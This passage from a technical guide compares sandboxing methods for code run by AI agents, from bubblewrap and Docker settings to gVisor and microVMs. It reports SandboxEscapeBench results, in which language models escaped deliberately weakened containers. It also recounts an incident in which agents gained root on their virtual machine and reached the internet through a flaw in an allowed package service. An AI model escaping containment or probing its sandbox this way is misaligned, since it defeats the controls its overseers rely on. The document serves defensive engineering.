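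Codex used to rely on Landlock, but *Harness Engineering* found that OpenAI now keeps it only as a fallback and compiles its own copy of bubblewrap. A probable reason is that a Landlock rule allowing writes to a folder also allows writes to everything inside it, while bubblewrap can make a folder read-only inside a writable one. Codex needs this because, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it lets commands write to a project but keeps a few folders within it read-only, such as `.git` and `.codex`.

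Many people apparently run coding agents without any of these protections. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports an informal survey in which fewer than 40% of 68 users ran their agent in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited the respondents through his own contacts, a startup community and university forums, so the figure may not hold for users in general.

### Policies that are hard to write

Codex needs protected folders because a sandbox limits what a command does while it runs, but not what other programs later do with the files it wrote. If a command could edit the agent's settings, it could loosen the sandbox for the next command. If it could change a shell's start-up file, its code would run with the user's full rights the next time the user opened a terminal. Claude Code therefore keeps a long list of files that commands can't change, even in folders where they can write. The sales job avoids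 this problem because it writes only its answer.

Exceptions can also undo a policy. Anthropic warns that a command with access to Docker's control socket effectively has access to the whole machine, because it can use Docker to act outside the sandbox. Docker commands don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so users may be tempted to exempt them.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may offer to run it again outside. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without one. Both behaviours help a developer get work done, and both can be turned off in settings. In the `bwrap` example, `bwrap` starts Python, so the sales job would fail if the sandbox couldn't start. Failing is the better default for an application that runs jobs unattended.

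### When the system lacks the feature

A sandbox that works on one Linux machine may fail on another. Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox* lists seven Linux sandboxing mechanisms, including kernel namespaces, seccomp, AppArmor and Landlock. The browser selects among them based on what the kernel supports.

User namespaces cause the most trouble. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu's default AppArmor rules have prevented the sandboxing tool bubblewrap from creating them. Ubuntu restricts them because a user namespace gives an ordinary program access to parts of the kernel that only administrators could otherwise use, and a flaw there could give that program control of the machine.

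The makers of coding agents suggest different remedies. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a command that lifts Ubuntu's restriction for every program on the machine. Anthropic has users add an AppArmor rule that exempts only `bwrap`, which is safer because other programs stay restricted. Landlock isn't affected by the restriction because it doesn't need user namespaces.

Bubblewrap may also fail inside a container, because the container can block operations that Bubblewrap needs. Claude Code has a setting that gets around this, but Anthropic says it considerably weakens the sandbox. OpenAI suggests turning off Codex's own sandbox and relying on the container for isolation, but warns that a malicious project could then steal anything inside the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

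### The shared kernel

Every mechanism in this section depends on the same kernel as the rest of the machine, which is why Prasakis puts bubblewrap, Landlock and Seatbelt in the same class as containers. Hostile code that exploits a kernel flaw can get past all of them, and Stowers says that sandbubble offers no protection against unknown kernel flaws.

A seccomp filter reduces this danger, because code can't exploit a flaw in a system call it isn't allowed to make. The sales job needs few system calls once Python has loaded, so its filter can be strict. A coding agent that runs compilers, package managers and test suites needs far more, so hostile code can reach much more of the kernel.

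## How much stronger is a container, and where does it fail?

The bubblewrap example confines the sales job much as a container would. Linux has no single container feature, so a container engine such as Docker combines kernel namespaces and seccomp with other kernel features, and adds a way to package files. NCC Group's paper on hardening Linux containers lists control groups, reduced rights for the administrator account, and access rules like AppArmor's among those other features.

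### What a container engine adds

A container starts from an image, a packaged file system that holds a program and everything the program needs. An image for the sales job would contain Python and its standard library, and could also contain pandas with its compiled parts. The bubblewrap example borrowed Python from the host's `/usr`, so the job could read whatever else was there. An image contains only what its builder put in, and the versions are the same on every machine.

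A control group is a set of processes whose total resource use the kernel measures and limits. The `setrlimit` memory cap applies to each process separately, so a job with ten processes could use ten times the cap. A control group also counts the memory its processes actually use, so a numerical library that fails under the launcher's cap may run in a container with the same limit.

Linux also divides the power of root, the administrator account, into about forty capabilities, such as loading code into the kernel or changing a file's owner. Docker removes most of them, so root inside a container is much weaker than root on the host. But without a user namespace, the kernel still treats both as the same account, so an attacker who escapes as root is more dangerous than one who escapes as an ordinary user. The consultancy iVision quotes Docker's advice to run the program as an unprivileged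 user, or to use a user namespace if that isn't possible.

Docker also applies a seccomp filter, so the developer doesn't have to write one. The filter blocks several dozen system calls that ordinary programs rarely need. But it also has to suit databases and web servers, so it allows far more calls than the sales job uses.

### The sales job in a container

EffGen, the agent framework for small language models, runs untrusted code in Docker by default in production. Srivastava and colleagues list five settings for the container, which EffGen creates for a single run:

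| Setting | Effect on the sales job | Docker's default without it |
|---|---|---|
| `--read-only` | The job can't change the container's file system | The job can write files until the host's disk is full |
| `--network=none` | The job has no outside connection | The job can reach the internet, and often the company's internal services |
| `--cap-drop=ALL` | Root in the container has no capabilities | Root keeps about a dozen |
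| `--pids-limit=100` | The job can have at most 100 processes and threads | No limit |
| `--memory=256m` | The kernel kills the job if it needs more than 256 MB | No limit |

The default container settings suit a company that packages and trusts its own web server. For the sales job, the most serious problem is open network access, because injected code could send the sales figures anywhere.

EffGen's listed settings don't include a processor limit or an unprivileged user. If the host has swap space (disk that the kernel uses when memory runs short), Docker lets the job use another 256 MB of it. The limit of 100 processes stops a job from starting so many that the host fails, but it doesn't enforce the rule against starting other programs. That rule matters less here, because any program the job starts has access to the same files, has no network and shares the job's memory limit.

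The command below adds the missing limits to EffGen's five:

```sh
docker run --rm --interactive --name sales-job-1 \
    --read-only --network=none --cap-drop=ALL \
    --pids-limit=100 --memory=256m \
    --memory-swap=256m --cpus=1 --ulimit cpu=5 \
    --user=65534:65534 --security-opt=no-new-privileges \
    --log-driver=none \
    --mount=type=bind,source=/srv/sales-job,target=/data,readonly \
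    --workdir=/data \
    python:3.14-slim python -I -
```

The application sends the model's code to this command as input, and the job can read `sales.csv` from its working folder. The container doesn't inherit the application's environment variables, so the password stays outside the container. The `--cpus` setting limits how fast the job can use processor time, and `--ulimit cpu=5` limits how much each process can use in total. `--user` selects an account without special rights, and `no-new-privileges` stops the job from gaining rights through a program it starts.

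The application still needs its own timeout. When time runs out, it has to run `docker kill sales-job-1` as well as kill the `docker` command, because a background service runs the container. It should do the same if the job prints too much, because the launcher's 64 KB limit on files no longer covers output that Docker passes along. With `--log-driver=none`, Docker doesn't save its own copy of the output.

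That background service normally runs as root, which makes access to Docker's control socket dangerous, as Anthropic warns. An application needs this access to launch its own containers, whereas the bubblewrap example didn't. A small separate service can hold the permission instead and accept only requests to run a sales job. Docker can also run without root.

Another risk is that EffGen automatically switches to a subprocess started with `unshare` when Docker is missing. This leaves the host's files visible and sets no memory limit. A developer who tested EffGen with Docker might not notice that a new server lacks it. Version 0.2.10, from May 2026, couldn't use a microVM instead, because its Firecracker option was a placeholder that raised an error when selected.

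### What control of the interpreter gains an attacker

If hostile code takes complete control of the interpreter, it can change any Python object and run native code. Every in-process restriction then fails, and the attacker can read the application's password.

In the container, the same control gains the attacker very little. The process holds no password, only the sales figures that the job was already allowed to read. To get anything else, the attacker has to make a system call, and the kernel applies the same rules to that call as before. So the attacker needs a flaw in the kernel, a mistake in the container's settings, or something useful that the settings allow.

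A container gives the defender much stronger protection. The processor prevents ordinary programs from changing the kernel's memory, so introspection is useless against the kernel. The kernel was also designed to run programs for users who don't trust each other, and its developers treat any way around its checks as a flaw to fix.

Developers also don't need to vet packages for the container, as they do for the smolagents executor. Inside the container, pandas runs with only the job's permissions, even if it contains a serious flaw.

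None of this is unique to Docker, because the same kernel enforces the limits in the bubblewrap example.

### Why the shared kernel is still a lot to trust

Victor Stinner's complaint that pysandbox relied on too much C code also applies to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. Much of that code supports hardware that a given machine doesn't have, and a container can reach only part of the rest, but that part is still very large. The kernel does better than pysandbox because its developers built it to withstand hostile programs, but they still make mistakes.

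One mistake may be enough to let an attacker escape a container, as Podala Narasimha points out, and the attacker then has access to the host and every other container on it. MITRE, a non-profit research organization, says that kernels typically have a larger attack surface than hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines, and that containers are therefore generally considered weaker than virtual machines.

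Weaknesses can also be in software other than the kernel, such as the program that sets up each container and the systems that manage containers across many machines. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys that have catalogued more than 200 weaknesses in the layers of software around containers.

### Putting another kernel in between

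gVisor, Kata Containers and Firecracker all keep the job's system calls away from the host's kernel, or at least most of them.

gVisor is an open-source project from Google. It is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program on the host. When the sales job calls `open("sales.csv")`, gVisor receives the system call and handles it in its own code. It then asks the host for the file's contents, using a much smaller set of system calls than a normal program can make. An attacker who wants to exploit the host's kernel has to break gVisor first.

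Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A pod is a group of containers that belong together in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers on many machines. The virtual machine's kernel handles the call to `open`, and the host receives only requests from the virtual machine's simulated hardware, such as its disk.

Firecracker creates microVMs, which work in the same way. Kata can run on top of it, or a company can build its own service around it. Prasakis says that Amazon uses Firecracker for Lambda and Fargate, which run customers' code, and that companies that rent out sandboxes for agents, such as E2B and Vercel, also use microVMs.

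| | What handles the job's system calls | What an attacker who controls Python still has to break |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel |
| gVisor | A second kernel, running as a program on the host | gVisor, then the host's kernel through fewer system calls |
| Kata Containers | A separate kernel in a small virtual machine | That kernel, then the virtual machine software |
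| Firecracker | A separate kernel in a microVM | Usually that kernel, then the virtual machine software |

In a microVM, a kernel flaw that would let code escape from an ordinary container gives the attacker control of only the microVM's own kernel. If the microVM contains one sales job and nothing else, the attacker gains little.

Prasakis, who built a microVM sandbox, describes this as an architectural argument and warns that security also depends on how well a product implements the design. The virtual machine software can have its own flaws. The argument applies only to attacks on the host, and a microVM with an open network can leak the sales figures as easily as a container can.

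### What the extra isolation costs

Starting a container takes longer than starting a process because the engine has to prepare the file system, kernel namespaces and control group. The doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) gives 200–500 ms for a Docker container started from scratch and about 50 ms for one from a pool created in advance.

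These figures seem to be estimates. They appear in an analysis of an algorithm's complexity, with no machine, container image or number of runs specified. By contrast, Maloyan names the processor for another of his security mechanisms and reports a measured overhead of less than 0.1 ms per call.

The figure for a new container is at least plausible. The preliminary Sandlock test described earlier implies about 220 ms for Docker.

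At these speeds, start-up time hardly matters for one sales job, but it matters more for an agent that works in many steps. If each of 20 steps gets a new container, Maloyan's figures imply a total start-up time of 4–10 seconds, or about 1 second with a pool.

A pool of waiting containers uses memory, and it is safe only if the application discards each container after one job. Podala Narasimha warns that a sandbox reused across users can carry contamination from one session to the next. He recommends a new sandbox for each session and says that pools prepared in advance make this practical.

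Once running, an ordinary container adds very little overhead, because its code runs directly on the processor and its system calls go straight to the host's kernel. The message times in the Sandlock test are consistent with this.

gVisor adds work to every system call. Podala Narasimha notes that this slows down programs that make many of them, but he reports no measurements. The sales job reads its file in large blocks and spends most of its time in Python, so it should lose little. Importing pandas opens many library files, so a job that uses pandas may start noticeably more slowly.

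A virtual machine has to start a kernel for each job, which takes time and memory. After that, ordinary calculation runs at nearly full speed. Sharing files is also less convenient than with Docker, because Firecracker can't mount a folder from the host. The application has to put `sales.csv` on a virtual disk or send it over a connection.

Published start-up times are hard to compare because they depend on the image, the machine, and how much the engine has prepared in advance. A developer can get a more useful figure by timing a few hundred runs of the real job on the server that will host it. Once gVisor is installed, adding `--runtime=runsc` to the Docker command runs the same test under gVisor, with the same image and settings.

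### Mistakes in settings and known flaws

Marchand, O Cathain and their colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, built a test called SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well language models can escape from containers. Of its 18 scenarios, four involve systems that manage containers, eight involve container settings or the software that starts containers, and six involve the kernel. The researchers planted a known weakness in each scenario. They tell the model to read a file on the host and let it run commands in the container, usually as root. Each container runs in a virtual machine so that a successful escape does no harm.

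The researchers first gave each model five runs per scenario, with 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their runs. They did well on the two easiest of the five levels, which cover mistakes an expert could exploit in under half an hour. They escaped in 40% of runs at the middle level and never at the two hardest. Many runs cost about $1, so an attacker could afford a lot of attempts.

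Those results soon became outdated. The revised paper reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every scenario at least once. In each of its 14 failed runs, the model had damaged the sandbox, which then stopped responding.

The paper compares this 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, but the 56% is the share of runs that succeeded, while the 100% is the share of scenarios that Mythos Preview solved in at least one run. Mythos Preview failed 14 of its 90 runs (five for each of 18 scenarios), so its success rate per run was about 84%. It also had 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original budget, and the researchers found that success rises with the budget. The improvement is still large, because no model in the first group had solved any of the hardest scenarios.

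Every scenario contains a weakness, so these rates don't apply to a carefully configured container on an up-to-date kernel. Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, which covers the original results, reports that every escape used a known mistake or a published vulnerability and that the tests uncovered no new flaws.

A capable model will probably find any weakness that exists. While building the test, the researchers accidentally left four escape routes open and discovered them when models used them. They were specialists building a secure environment, so an ordinary company could easily make similar mistakes.

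The sales job's command avoids the common configuration mistakes because it gives the container no special privileges, no access to Docker's control socket and no writable folder from the host. Known flaws in the kernel or the container software require prompt updates. Neither careful configuration nor updates help against a kernel flaw that nobody has published.

### Services that the sandbox allows

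In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents were running in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them offline. The sandbox let them use an internal package service to install software without a direct internet connection, and they reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that service.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the boundary around the agents' code had also failed. Two agents had gained root access to the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it had another way out through the package service.

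A stronger boundary around each container would have made the first step harder, but the agents could have reached the package service from a microVM too. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with independent network controls at the sandbox and around the wider cluster of machines. It is also restricting or replacing the services that remain reachable.

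With `--network=none`, the sales job has no package service to attack. If the job needs pandas, the developer can put it in the image before any untrusted code runs. Installing packages in advance is harder for a coding agent, because it may not be clear which ones it needs until it has started work.

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents, had two problems of this kind. Its Code Interpreter runs agents' code in Firecracker microVMs. The security company BeyondTrust found that a helper library for installing packages could let attackers run commands inside the sandbox and obtain credentials stored there. According to Infosecurity Magazine, BeyondTrust said the Firecracker isolation held.

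Running commands inside a sandbox meant for untrusted code isn't an escape. The main danger was exposure of the credentials, which could happen only if an attacker could influence a package name, the library was out of date, and the customer had attached an access role to the sandbox. That role determined how much damage an attacker could do in the customer's other Amazon services. The sales job doesn't need such a role, so an attacker would find no credentials there.

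The library's first defence was a list of forbidden characters. *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), a June bulletin from Amazon Web Services (AWS), calls that list incomplete. BeyondTrust then found a way around the stricter check that replaced it, and AWS published a second bulletin, *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), in July. RestrictedPython's deny list was also incomplete.

BeyondTrust had also reported that AgentCore's sandbox mode still allowed DNS queries, which look up a site's network address from its name, and that data could leave the sandbox this way. The Hacker News reported in March 2026 that Amazon considered this intended behaviour. Amazon advised customers who need complete isolation to use a different mode, which runs the sandbox inside a private network the customer controls.

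A customer who read "no network access" could reasonably have expected DNS lookups to fail too. Developers should therefore test a network ban by trying both connections and DNS lookups from inside the sandbox. Docker's `--network=none` blocks both because the container has no external network interface to send them through.

Sorting the cases by cause shows where a microVM would have helped:

| Cause | Case | Would a microVM around each job help? |
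|---|---|---|
| Configuration | SandboxEscapeBench's exposed controls and excessive privileges | Often, if the exposed control is inside the microVM too |
| Kernel | SandboxEscapeBench's known kernel flaws | Yes, because the attacker gains only the microVM's kernel |
| Permitted service | OpenAI's package service | No, if the microVM can reach the same service |
| Permitted service | AgentCore's credentials and DNS lookups | No, because AgentCore already used microVMs |

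### Is a container good enough for hostile code?

Several organizations with no commercial interest in microVM sandboxes agree with the companies selling them that containers are inadequate. According to Marchand and colleagues, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that standard containers generally don't provide a strong security boundary on their own. The NCSC recommends a hypervisor as a bare minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove unneeded network access and other privileges. Marchand and colleagues also advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. PEP 551 also called for hypervisor-level isolation.

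Microsoft takes the same position, although it sells the alternative. It does not consider a shared kernel a sufficient boundary for "hostile multi-tenant workloads", even with Linux containers. It calls an environment hostile if several workloads share a machine and even one of them can't be trusted. A sales job that shares a server with the application would qualify, even if the company has no other customers on that server.

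Microsoft's policy on flaws in Windows containers follows from this view. Microsoft treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if it lets code escape from a container with its own virtual machine. If the flaw lets a process with administrator rights escape from an ordinary Windows container, Microsoft fixes it as a normal bug, so developers who rely on ordinary containers can't expect an urgent fix.

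Even Docker, which is best known for containers, uses microVMs to run coding agents in its Docker Sandboxes product, according to Prasakis's comparison of sandboxes for coding agents.

The case for a hardened container is that most of these warnings concern default settings or machines shared by parties who don't trust each other. The settings for the sales job remove network access, root's capabilities and every valuable secret. An attacker would then need a kernel flaw that the default seccomp filter leaves reachable and that the company hasn't patched. Someone with an unpublished flaw of that kind probably won't use it just to get one company's sales figures.

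That last point has become weaker because it depends on flaws being expensive to find, and the agents in the OpenAI incident found previously unknown ones while working on routine tests. Those agents had no guardrails and were unusually capable, and the best-documented of the flaws were in other software, not the Linux kernel. Even so, a developer can no longer assume that only a well-funded attacker could get past a patched kernel.

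The harm an escape can do also depends on what else is on the host. If the application and its password run on the same machine, one kernel flaw exposes the password. The company could instead rent an ordinary virtual machine that runs only sales job containers. An attacker who escaped from a container would then find other sales jobs and their files, but no password. Replacing the virtual machine regularly would limit how long the attacker could stay. This setup follows the National Cyber Security Centre's advice without a microVM for every job, and it is enough if all the jobs belong to one company. If they belong to competing customers, each customer would need a separate virtual machine, because one escape could expose a rival's figures.
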